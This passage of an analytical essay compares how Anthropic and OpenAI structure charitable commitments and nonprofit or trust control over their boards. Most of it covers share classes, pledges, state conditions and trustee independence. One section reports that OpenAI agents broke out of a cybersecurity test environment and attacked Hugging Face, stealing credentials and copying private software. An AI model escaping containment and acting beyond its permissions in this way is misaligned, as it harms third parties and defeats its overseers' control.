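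*0.05P = 0.2P − 0.00191G*, so *P = 0.0127G*,

or a profit of about $1.53 trillion. The shares are worth more in every outcome short of an extreme windfall, and those are the outcomes most people expect.

The charity can also sell its shares and spend the money immediately, but it then loses its claim on later profits. A charity that sold a $70 billion stake before the company's value rose tenfold would miss out on another $630 billion. So a plan that relies on donated shares to distribute an extreme windfall needs a rule requiring the charity to keep some of them.

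O'Keefe and colleagues describe a version that combines both approaches, in which the company must issue new shares to a nonprofit once its profit or market value passes a threshold. Anthropic adopted a similar plan in October 2026, but without an obligation to issue the shares.

### Anthropic's public benefit fund

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced that the company would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. Possible uses include large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups, such as workers affected by AI. The fund may not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving.

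Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports from the company's filing that Anthropic has contributed 846.8 million shares to the fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the listing price of $83. The shares are Class N (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*), which normally has no vote (Anthropic, 2026, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*). The fund therefore transfers money, at most, and does not change who controls the company.

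Anthropic also keeps control of the fund, which is a limited liability company it wholly owns. Anthropic's board therefore has final authority over the fund unless the company has bound itself otherwise. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of that board. Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not said who would oversee the fund or receive its money. In late November, according to Canelakes, the company was still promising to publish details of the fund's governance in the coming months and had no timetable for giving anything away.

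Because the company wholly owns the fund, the shares that make up the 5% stay within the group, and the other shareholders are no poorer. They give something up only when the fund donates the shares, or sells them and donates the proceeds. Until then, no charity has a claim it could take to court. OpenAI's Foundation, by contrast, is a separate nonprofit with its own legal duties, and it owns its stock outright.

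Anthropic says it chose this form over a tax-exempt charity so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. That is a reasonable aim, especially if the company wants to pay large numbers of people directly. But an independent company with its own board could have provided much of the same flexibility.

The 2% additions most resemble a windfall clause, because the public share would grow with success. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* gives the baseline as the $83 listing price, which puts the next step at about $124.50. The wording leaves open how later steps are measured. If each step requires a 50% rise from the step before, a tenfold increase in value would pass five steps and bring the fund to 15% of the company. If each step is half of the original baseline, the same increase would pass 18 steps and bring the fund to 41%. At ten times the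 listing value, or $15 trillion, the difference is about $3.9 trillion. On either reading, the board may decline to add anything, so the company isn't bound to share more as its value grows.

### The founders' and employees' pledges

The founders hold about 1.7 billion shares, including some options, based on the holdings Financial Express lists from the amended prospectus. At $83 a share, the 80% they have pledged to charity is worth $113 billion, more than the public benefit fund. According to Canelakes, the filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that aren't legally binding. The founders have not settled the amounts, the timing or the recipients. They can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing.

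A revocable pledge has some force, because the founders made theirs publicly and would be embarrassed to keep the money. But in AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), the historian Benjamin Soskis says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". The same article reports that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 instead of relying on a pledge.

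Employees have also pledged shares, and Anthropic has taken on an obligation to match them. About half of the staff take part. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each share pledged by newer ones. UA.News reports that the company has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. The match depends on employees going through with their gifts. Some of the shares will go into donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends grants over time. These have no minimum annual payout, so the money could stay there for years.

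According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*, Anthropic said that about 20% of its shares would serve the public good, counting all the commitments. The published figures add up to nearly 18%. The table values the commitments at the listing price and measures them against the company's fully diluted shares at the end of June. The employee figure is based on a TechCrunch estimate.

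| Commitment | Share of the company | Value at $83 a share | Who decides where it goes | What is binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit fund | 5% | $70 billion | Anthropic's board | Shares contributed, but to Anthropic's own subsidiary |
| Further 2% additions | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic's board | Nothing, because the board has discretion |
| Company match | 3.2% | $46 billion | Employees | The match, if the employee donates |
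| Employees' pledges | 1.4% | $20 billion | Employees | Unclear, and depends on follow-through |
| Founders' pledges | 8% | $113 billion | Each founder | Nothing |

Nearly half of the total is therefore what seven people have said they intend to give, and more than a quarter is stock that Anthropic still controls. Two days after the listing, Faisal wrote that none of the money from the fund, the employees' pledges or the match had yet reached a charity.

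Anthropic could turn its fund into a real share-based windfall clause by transferring the shares to a recipient it doesn't own, making the 2% additions automatic at published valuations, and giving the recipient the right to sue if the company failed to issue them. Investors would then know how much of the company they might lose at each level of success, and could factor that into what they pay for shares.

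## Giving a nonprofit control of the board

Anthropic's public benefit fund owns nonvoting shares. For years, by contrast, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had full authority over the business, though in 2023 the nonprofit reportedly held about 2% of the equity in the capped-profit company, plus its claim to everything above the investors' caps, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by organizers of the open letter against the recapitalization.

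### How OpenAI's nonprofit controls the company

The owners of a limited liability company can sign an operating agreement that leaves every decision to a named manager, however little of the company that manager owns. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the manager of the capped-profit company, so investors bought a claim on profits but got no vote on who ran it. Weiss explains that an operating agreement can also loosen or remove the duties that managers would otherwise owe to investors. The nonprofit's directors could therefore dismiss the chief executive by a simple vote.

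The recapitalization of October 2025 replaced this contract with a corporation, OpenAI Group, with shareholders and its own board. The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of the ordinary stock and a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still choose the board. New investors don't dilute this right either, because it doesn't depend on how many ordinary shares exist.

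The other shareholders' one power over the board is to remove directors, which takes two-thirds of the vote and is limited to a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation then appoints the replacements.

Suppose every ordinary share has one vote and the Foundation votes against a removal. The other owners hold 74% of the shares and need 66.7%, so nine-tenths of their shares must vote in favor. If the Foundation had sold its stake, two-thirds of all shares would still be enough, but other owners would hold all of them. The Foundation's ordinary shares therefore help protect its control, and selling them would weaken that protection, a drawback Bracy doesn't mention.

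Class N shares also give the Foundation several vetoes. Without its written approval, OpenAI Group can't change its mission, sell itself or its main assets, or issue more Class N shares. It also needs that approval to create other shares that vote on directors, except for one existing class of stock.

| | Before October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the nonprofit's control | It controls the company's manager | Class N shares |
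| Who runs the company | The nonprofit's board, through the manager | A separate board that the Foundation appoints |
| Can investors remove directors? | No | Yes, by a two-thirds vote and within the yearly limit |
| Where the mission comes before profit | Every decision | Safety and security decisions |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No right beyond its other powers |

The nonprofit lost the most control over ordinary business decisions. Outside safety and security, the directors of OpenAI Group now weigh the mission against shareholders' financial interests, as directors of any public benefit corporation do. Not For Private Gain gives lobbying as an example of a decision where the two might conflict and the mission no longer has to take priority.

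### The conditions that California and Delaware obtained

In a May letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said that after talks with civic leaders and the states of California and Delaware, the nonprofit's board had decided to keep control of the company.

Delaware had a say because OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated there. Under its law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state. Both attorneys general agreed not to object, in return for conditions that the California Attorney General (2025) set out in a signed memorandum with the nonprofit. Delaware announced a very similar list. The main conditions are these:

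- OpenAI Group has the same mission as the nonprofit.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board, can order precautions up to halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair serves only on the nonprofit's board, but may attend every meeting of the company's board and sees everything its directors see.
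- Within a year, at least one more director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- The company must supply the staff, research and models that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

The power to halt a release is the strongest of these, because the committee doesn't have to show that a model has crossed an agreed danger threshold. The limits of the committee's authority are harder to establish, because OpenAI has not published a definition of "safety and security". The committee's powers come from an unpublished September 2024 board resolution and from a contract between the nonprofit and the company. Not For Private Gain (2026) asks, for instance, whether the committee had any say in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. If the company treats such a contract as ordinary business, the mission-only rule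 doesn't apply to it.

The memorandum sets no penalty for breach. Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and California's attorney general keeps the state's existing powers over charities. A judge could presumably order OpenAI to keep its promises, but undoing the recapitalization would be far harder once new investors had bought in. The states had the most bargaining power just before the deal closed, when SoftBank's investment depended on the deal.

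California must receive at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to certain changes, including a new mission for the company, a change of control or a cut in the Class N rights. The state can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, and the 21 days don't begin until the notice is complete. But California has no veto, so if it objects, its lawyers have three weeks to study the transaction and persuade a court to stop it. The nonprofit's board may also give up its Class N shares. That would probably count as a change of control and require notice, though the memorandum leaves the decision to the board.

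A plan that relies on a state attorney general also depends on the office's resources. Weiss quotes Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, two scholars of nonprofit ownership, as saying that enforcement of charity law is often weak because resources are limited. A state may also hesitate to press a company hard if it wants the company to stay. The first condition in California's memorandum is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in the state, and the preamble discusses jobs and tax revenue at length. California did, however, go to court in November 2026.

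### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The most important test of the nonprofit's control came under the earlier structure. On 17 November 2023 its board removed Altman as chief executive and director, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

People the board needed opposed Altman's dismissal. Microsoft announced that he would lead a new AI team there. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless he returned, and investors considered writing their holdings down to zero. Five days after the dismissal, the board reinstated Altman as chief executive. Three of the four directors who had supported his removal lost their seats. Musk later alleged in a lawsuit that Altman had hand-picked some of their replacements and that Microsoft had approved them.

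The legal arrangement worked as written, because the board removed Altman and nobody could sue to reinstate him. But the directors needed the staff to run the company, and they risked losing them if they held firm. Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave believable because it had the money and computers to employ them, and it already held a license to much of OpenAI's technology. Employees who left with Altman could expect to keep working on similar models with the same colleagues.

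Equity gave many employees a financial reason to want Altman back, but some also trusted him more than the board, which had given them little explanation. The episode is strong evidence that a nonprofit board can't easily remove a popular chief executive without first winning over the staff. It is weaker evidence about smaller decisions, such as delaying a model for more tests, because few employees would resign over them.

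After the recapitalization, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen went further, calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because, he said, there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). But the board's dismissal of Sam Altman was at least an attempt to do so, and the safety committee has since had some success.

### Can overseers without a stake resist investors?

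Weiss argues from cases like this one that directors who don't share in the profits still depend on people who do, for money, computers and skilled work. In his example, a startup's directors care only about society, but an investor threatens to cut off funding unless the startup releases a product at once. A safety feature would make the product slightly less profitable but raise its net value to society by 10 units. If the startup closes, society gains nothing.

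| Value to society without the feature | With the feature | Result if nobody threatens the directors | Result under the threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release, 0 | No release, 0 | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature, 5 | The company closes, 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature, 15 | Immediate release, 5 | 10 |

In the bottom row, even honest, careful directors give in, because a worthwhile product without the feature is better than no product. Only directors who put reducing risk above everything else would refuse, and Weiss thinks they would do harm by blocking products whose benefits outweigh their dangers.

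The example assumes that the investor would carry out the threat. Suppose the investor's stake is worth $100 million after an immediate release, $90 million after a release with the feature, and nothing if the company closes. Cutting off the money would cost the investor $90 million to avoid a loss of $10 million, and directors who know this can disregard the threat. The threat becomes credible if the investor has another way to use what the startup has built. An investor who could hire the staff, use a license to the technology and recover $95 million would be better off letting the company close. Microsoft's position in November 2023 was much closer to this second case.

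A drafter can therefore strengthen the overseers without changing any voting rights. The company can avoid depending on one investor for money, computing and customers at once, and can refuse that investor a license that would remain useful if the company failed. A cash reserve would let the directors hold out for a while if investors withheld funding, but few reserves could cover spending on OpenAI's scale for long. The Foundation's wealth would be little help, because most of it is OpenAI stock, which would probably lose value in the same crisis.

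Stopping staff from leaving for a competitor is even harder, because California courts refuse to enforce most noncompete agreements. So the board has to persuade employees to stay by explaining a safety decision to them before a rival offers them jobs.

### What outside overseers may not know

Weiss also questions whether overseers will have the knowledge they need. They need technical skill to judge what a system will do, and an understanding of policy to judge how its behavior would affect other people. He contrasts a missile-control system that chooses targets by an opaque method with a program that recommends music. Anyone can see that losing control of the missiles would be a disaster, but predicting whether the system will follow its instructions requires deep technical knowledge. The music program may be easy to understand, but its effects on a country's culture are not. Outside directors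 may be good at overseeing the music program but bad at overseeing the missile system.

Founders and managers usually know their own technology best. An outside director may also suspect an honest manager of self-interest and block a safe product. Weiss concludes that where safety depends mostly on technical judgment, founders who want profits might sometimes make better decisions than disinterested outsiders.

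Whether outside directors are better judges than managers depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In a hypothetical set of 100 models, 10 are dangerous. The managers recognize nine of these but release four of the nine anyway because they want the revenue, so five dangerous models are released. Outside directors recognize only seven but stop them all, so three are released. They also wrongly delay nine safe models that the managers would have released. The outside directors therefore prevent two more dangerous releases but cause nine needless delays, which makes them the better judges if a dangerous release does more than four and a half times as much harm as a needless delay. It almost certainly does for a model that could help someone build a weapon, but it may not for a music program.

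A nonprofit's overseers can also add their judgment to the managers' instead of replacing it. OpenAI's committee can add its veto to the company's own safety review. In the example, if the managers let five dangerous models through and the directors independently catch 70% of them, 1.5 are released on average. Weiss accepts that outsiders have little reason to doubt managers who call a product dangerous even though they stand to profit from it, so each group's warnings are useful to the other.

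The real gain would be smaller, because overseers who learn about a model only from its developers will tend to miss what the developers miss. So overseers need their own staff and direct access to the systems, as well as expertise.

### The first year under the new terms

Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Safety and Security Committee. He testified in the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model's release, and that its requests for more information had delayed other releases. He said the company had not pushed back. His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee can affect releases, though Not For Private Gain notes that outsiders do not know when or why it acted. The committee existed before the recapitalization, so some of these delays may predate the new terms.

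A much harder test came in July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of their test environment. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. They ran code on its servers, stole credentials and copied private software. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity to the evaluation but decided they didn't need to stop it. The company took a week to realize that its own models were behind the attack.

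A veto over releases can't prevent this kind of accident, because the models did the damage before OpenAI released them. The committee also has authority over how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded better containment if it had known of the problem. Not For Private Gain found no public record of whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes. It also found no employee assigned to help the committee, whose members all serve part-time.

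OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation. In August OpenAI announced new safeguards, slowed some training and promised to revise the Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. These measures address the accident more than the complaint about staffing. At the trial Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said that the company "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The critics took this as a denial that the nonprofit has a safety role. Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so he may have meant only that the company does the daily work. Even so, a committee that can overrule the company needs people who don't report to the company's managers.

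The critics' other main complaint is that the two boards overlap. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince, bank executives whose companies are significant customers of OpenAI, to both boards. On 9 September Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, joined only the nonprofit's board. His appointment met the states' condition for another nonprofit-only director and added the technical knowledge that Weiss says outsiders often lack.

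*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published in October 2026, calls the timing "last minute" and concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". The complaint about timing is weak, because OpenAI made the appointment about seven weeks before the deadline. The complaint about numbers is much stronger, because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. If the company asks the Foundation to approve a merger or a change of mission, those nine people can make the request and then approve it, even if the other two directors object.

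OpenAI can reply that the law imposes a separate duty for each role. When those nine directors act for the Foundation, they must put the mission first, whatever they decided as directors of the company. The states' conditions require them to attend yearly training on this from outside lawyers and the company's own compliance officer. But the main difficulty is that a director who has spent months negotiating a merger for the company will find it hard to judge afresh whether it serves the Foundation's mission, even if they know the rules.

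The two independent directors can't win a vote, but they can ask for information, put objections on record and warn the attorneys general before a transaction closes. They may also be able to sue if their colleagues breach their duties. A plan's first nonprofit-only director is therefore probably worth more than the second or third, at least until such directors have a majority.

Some directors have private interests as well. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, hold shares, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Altman's stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI are reportedly worth more than $2 billion in total. These holdings matter for the condition that most directors be independent, because OpenAI Group's board decides who counts as independent.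 They don't prove that OpenAI paid too much or that anyone acted improperly.

The Foundation has its own financial interest. Its warrant pays only if OpenAI Group's share price rises far enough by a set date, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could lead the safety committee to favor speed. The effect may be small because the committee's members don't receive that money personally, but it would have been easy to avoid by giving the Foundation more ordinary shares instead of a warrant with a deadline.

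In its September review, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on three conditions: the mission-only rule for safety decisions, support for the nonprofit and the independence of the company's board. It declared no definite breaches, and it marked many other conditions "presumed compliant" because the evidence is private. OpenAI had not yet published its first annual report on its mission. Critics can count the directors who sit on both boards, but they depend on OpenAI to show how the committee reached its decisions.

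### Companies that foundations own

Nonprofit control is much older in northern Europe, where foundations have controlled large businesses for generations. A founder typically gave shares to a foundation, whose directors can't distribute its profits to themselves. The table gives approximate holdings in three such companies.

| Company | Charitable foundation's share of the capital | Who holds most of the votes |
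|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk, a Danish drug company | 28% | The foundation, with 77% |
| Carlsberg, a Danish brewer | 30% | The foundation, with about three-quarters |
| Bosch, a German engineering company | 94% | A separate partnership of trustees, with 93% |

The Danish foundations hold shares with extra votes, so both companies can sell most of their capital to outside investors. Bosch's founder and his successors instead gave the charity most of the dividends but no vote, and let a small group of business leaders decide how to run the company.

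In 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its control of the drug company Novo Nordisk to change the company's board. The company had lost ground to a competitor in obesity drugs, and the foundation wanted to replace more directors than the board would accept. The chair and six other directors stepped down, and the foundation's own chair took over as chair of the company. No revolt like the one at OpenAI followed. Investors also wanted better results, and a drug company keeps its patents and factories even if unhappy employees leave.

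These companies generally perform well. Eldar and Ørberg's *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* cites research by Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen that found strong financial performance among Danish companies owned by foundations. This is surprising because no owner personally profits from watching the managers closely. Thomsen and colleagues have also found that such companies borrow less, replace their managers less often, invest for longer periods and survive longer than companies with other owners.

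Founders rarely set up a foundation to hold a failing business, so some of this may reflect strength that the companies already had. The findings still count against the view that a company needs profit-seeking owners to be well run.

They offer much less support for nonprofit control as a way to make a company put safety before profit. Eldar and Ørberg distinguish two reasons for a nonprofit to control a business. Some nonprofits, such as those behind Novo Nordisk, Ikea and Rolex, want a steady income for their charitable work, and their companies try to make money much as competitors do. Other nonprofits want the business itself to serve a social purpose that may reduce its profits, as OpenAI's did before the recapitalization. Most of the well-known European successes are in the first group, and their owners seldom have to refuse a profitable product on principle.

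An income-seeking arrangement tends to fail when the profits never reach the charity's beneficiaries, while one with a social purpose tends to fail when outside investors pull the business toward profit. Eldar and Ørberg think the recapitalization moved OpenAI toward the income-seeking kind, because the Foundation now owns a large stake and plans to spend the proceeds on health and other causes. The safety committee preserves part of the older social purpose, so OpenAI now faces both risks.

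The other big difference is how the companies get capital. A foundation-owned company that borrows little and grows from its own profits can be patient. OpenAI spends far more than it earns and has repeatedly had to persuade investors to fund it. Foundation-owned companies can also raise money from investors. In 2007 the Carlsberg Foundation gave up a rule that it must own more than half of the brewer's capital, while keeping a majority of the votes, and Carlsberg then sold shares to pay for a large acquisition. OpenAI's Class N shares go further, since the OpenAI Foundation would keep its right to appoint directors however many new shares were issued. Investors couldn't outvote it on directors, but they could still refuse to fund the computers OpenAI needs.

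Hansmann and Thomsen's Danish research also bears on the overlapping boards. It compared foundation-owned companies with one another and found that they tended to be more profitable when the foundation's board kept some distance from the company's. This is a correlation among ordinary businesses, and it doesn't cover safety. But a board can judge managers more easily, for any purpose, if its members aren't also running the business with them.

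American law has done little to require such distance. It heavily taxes private foundations, which are typically funded by a single family or company, if they keep more than 20% of a business. It places few limits on other nonprofits that control businesses, including OpenAI's. Eldar and Ørberg would let nonprofits own businesses for income with fairly few restrictions, but would add outside checks on companies that claim a social purpose. They also think the law should focus less on a nonprofit's ties to its founders and donors, and more on its ties to investors in the business. For OpenAI, that would mean that most of the Foundation's directors had no seat on the company's board and no stake in the company's investors, suppliers or customers.

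## Giving control to an independent trust or a company without shareholders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has most of the separation that Eldar and Ørberg want between a nonprofit and the business it controls. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and don't sit on its board, but they choose or help choose four of the seven directors. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the trust has no claim on the company's money.

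### How the trust works

Anthropic created the trust in 2023. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company expected "key junctures" at which its decisions would affect people far beyond Anthropic. Directors elected by shareholders have a reason to put shareholders first at such moments, so Anthropic gave the right to elect most of the board to people who gain nothing from its profits.

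Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, and its purpose is the responsible development of AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. It has no beneficiaries who could sue trustees for neglecting their duties, so whoever sets up such a trust has to name someone to enforce it. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, Anthropic's legal advisers say that the company can sue the trustees, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough.

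The chapter points out that stockholders might sue trustees who harm the company, but have little reason to sue trustees who approve a profitable but unsafe product. Anthropic could largely fix this weakness by also giving an outside safety organization the right to sue.

Anthropic's board appointed the first five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors without a board vote. Their main power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which originally carried a very small financial claim, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic merged every 1,000 Class T shares into one in September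 2026, and that the trust now holds a single share with no economic rights and no expiration date.

The trust can use this share to elect and remove "Class T directors". According to NDTV Profit, it can't give orders to the company or dismiss the chief executive. If the trustees wanted a new chief executive, they would have to elect directors willing to appoint one.

The trust's power grew in stages. Anthropic's earlier charter gave the trust three of the five board seats from 24 May 2027, or eight months after the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic appears to have passed $6 billion by the first half of 2024, so *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* predicted that the trust would gain its majority in 2025 at the latest. The eight months began only when the board formally determined that the company had raised the money. The board could therefore have delayed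 the trust's majority by putting off that decision, but not beyond 24 May 2027.

### Who elects the seven directors

The board has since grown to seven seats. The trust elects three directors by itself, and stockholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Founders are expected to control that committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for this job, but it exempts companies in which one party elects most of the board, KSL explains. Anthropic therefore qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and the exemption lets a founder serve on a committee that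 can block the trust's choice for the seventh seat.

Anthropic describes the trust as electing a majority of the board, four of seven directors, but the trust controls only three of those four seats on its own. Suppose the trustees want to replace the chief executive, but the three directors elected by stockholders want to keep him. The trustees can fill their own three seats with people who agree with them, but the seventh director then breaks the tie, and the trustees can't replace that director without the committee's consent.

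The founders can't win such a vote without the seventh director either. This may be what Anthropic intended, since a director whom both sides accept is less likely to be loyal to just one of them. Boards also usually choose the members of their own committees. If Anthropic's does, a seventh director who sided with the trust could help replace the committee.

An empty seat is a bigger problem for the trust. In 2024 the trust chose its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps. His departure in May 2026 left three directors elected by the trust and three by stockholders. If the joint seat is vacant, the committee can preserve such a tie by refusing every candidate, and a tie usually leaves the existing managers in place. A deadline would solve this. For example, the trust could fill the seat alone if the committee had not approved anyone within 90 days.

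### The founders' special share

In practice, the founders control the stockholders' three seats. Their company, Founder LLC, holds the special Class F share, which has 50.1% of the general votes but no right to profits. Its voting weight adjusts automatically so that new stock can't dilute it, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Class A stock, which the public can buy, has the other 49.9% of the votes. Amazon, Google and other business partners hold nonvoting Class N shares.

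The seven founders each have one vote on how to use the Class F share. Four votes are usually enough, though some decisions need a larger majority, so Dario Amodei doesn't control the share alone. Public shareholders decide only when the founders can't reach a majority, because the share then generally follows the votes of Class A holders. For example, if Class A holders vote 60% to 40% against a proposal, the founders' 50.1% splits in the same proportion, and the proposal fails.

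The founders also vote their own Class A shares, which make up about 22% of the class and carry about 11% of all votes on general matters. If all seven agree, they have about 61% of the votes while owning about a tenth of the company.

Lichtenberg calculates that each founder could give away 98% of those shares and still have a say in the Class F vote. At the listing price, the remaining 2% would be worth about $400 million each. The founders have pledged to give most of their stock to charity, so their financial interest in Anthropic may shrink considerably while their control stays the same.

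Anthropic argues in its prospectus, quoted by The Straits Times, that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company also acknowledges that the structure could obstruct an unwanted merger or takeover, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. The structure therefore directly defends against the takeover that Hart and Zingales describe, in which a bidder buys out shareholders and drops the company's social commitments. A bidder who bought every Class A share would have 49.9% of the general votes and no power to remove the trust's directors.

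In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the danger with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much money that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him a poor choice to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh other interests against the price. Anthropic's special shares go further by preventing disappointed shareholders from replacing directors who refuse an offer.

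### When a special share ends

The Class F share can end if too few founders remain eligible. In September, before the prospectus became public, CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* relayed a report that founder control would depend on at least three founders keeping a minimum number of shares. According to Libnanews, the final prospectus says the countdown begins once fewer than three eligible founders have remained for 90 days in a row. After another 450 days, Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it, so the founders' control could last about 18 months after their number falls below three. The share can also end in other ways, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC.

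Once the Class F share is gone, Anthropic will divide its board into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Only one group will come up for election each year, which slows any attempt to take over the board.

| Special shares that exist | Who elects the directors |
|---|---|
| Class T and Class F | The trust elects three, the founders' votes decide three, and the seventh needs the consent of both the trust and the committee |
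| Class T only | The trust keeps its rights, and Class A holders elect the rest |
| Class F only | Presumably the founders' votes decide every seat |
| Neither | Presumably Class A holders elect everyone, but need two annual elections to replace a majority |

Anthropic would remain a public benefit corporation if the Class T share were lost. According to KSL, its directors would also remain bound by the provisions on its public purpose if someone with no commitment to the mission gained control of the share. But directors must balance several interests under those provisions, and courts give them wide discretion. A hostile owner could choose directors who favored profit, and it would be very hard to show that they had broken the law.

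### Who can overrule the trust?

The lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust let a supermajority of stockholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, as a protection in case the experiment went wrong. The required majority would rise over time, because Anthropic would have learned how the trust worked and because more powerful technology would call for a firmer commitment.

The larger the required majority, the easier it is to protect the trust. Suppose the requirement starts at 75% and later rises to 85%. The share of votes needed to save the trust then falls from just over 25% to just over 15%, so a group with 20% of the votes could protect it only after the increase.

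The online post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details of the trust and had never shown that it could do anything stockholders disliked. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, reports a similar warning from a 2026 Harvard Law paper, which criticized the arrangement because a supermajority of investors could end it.

Some power to overrule the trust remains after the listing, but investors can no longer use it on their own. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders will receive another special class of shares, Class E, which carries no right to profits and can be voted on only a few matters, presumably including changes to the trust's powers.

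This largely answers the older criticism, since Amazon, Google and the investment funds can't abolish the trust if it becomes inconvenient. But the trust is most likely to have to restrain the founders, who run the company and need only the employees' support to remove it. In 2023, OpenAI's employees got Altman reinstated by threatening to resign. Anthropic's employees also own valuable stock, and many admire their leaders, but they could support them by voting, without having to threaten anything. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), the law professor Jesse Fried considers the trust's authority watered down.

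Supporters can reply that the employees are a safeguard. Many joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety, and they could refuse to help the founders weaken the trust. But this safeguard depends on who works there when the vote takes place, and if a company triples its staff in two years, most of its employees may have joined for other reasons.

A company could make it harder for stockholders to abuse their power to overrule the trust by requiring two votes held a year apart, publishing the trustees' objections before each vote, and suspending the power while the trustees are trying to stop a particular release. Stockholders could still correct a mistake in the trust's design, but abolishing the trust would require a long public debate.

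### Independence and slow appointments

Most of the trust's first trustees had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited resources. Several of Anthropic's founders and early investors had similar ties. Although the trustees had no money at stake, critics have therefore questioned whether they were independent of the people they were supposed to check.

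Two of the five trustees soon left. Jason Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with his work at the research organization RAND. Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, left in April 2024 for a job at the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Anthropic said the trustees would elect replacements "in due course", according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Neither had a successor when the *Harvard Law Review* published its chapter in 2025.

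Matheny resigned, as a trustee who sees a possible conflict of interest should, and people with the right expertise but no financial ties to the industry are hard to find. The departures therefore aren't evidence of bad faith. But three trustees have less time and knowledge between them than five, and managers can win them over more easily.

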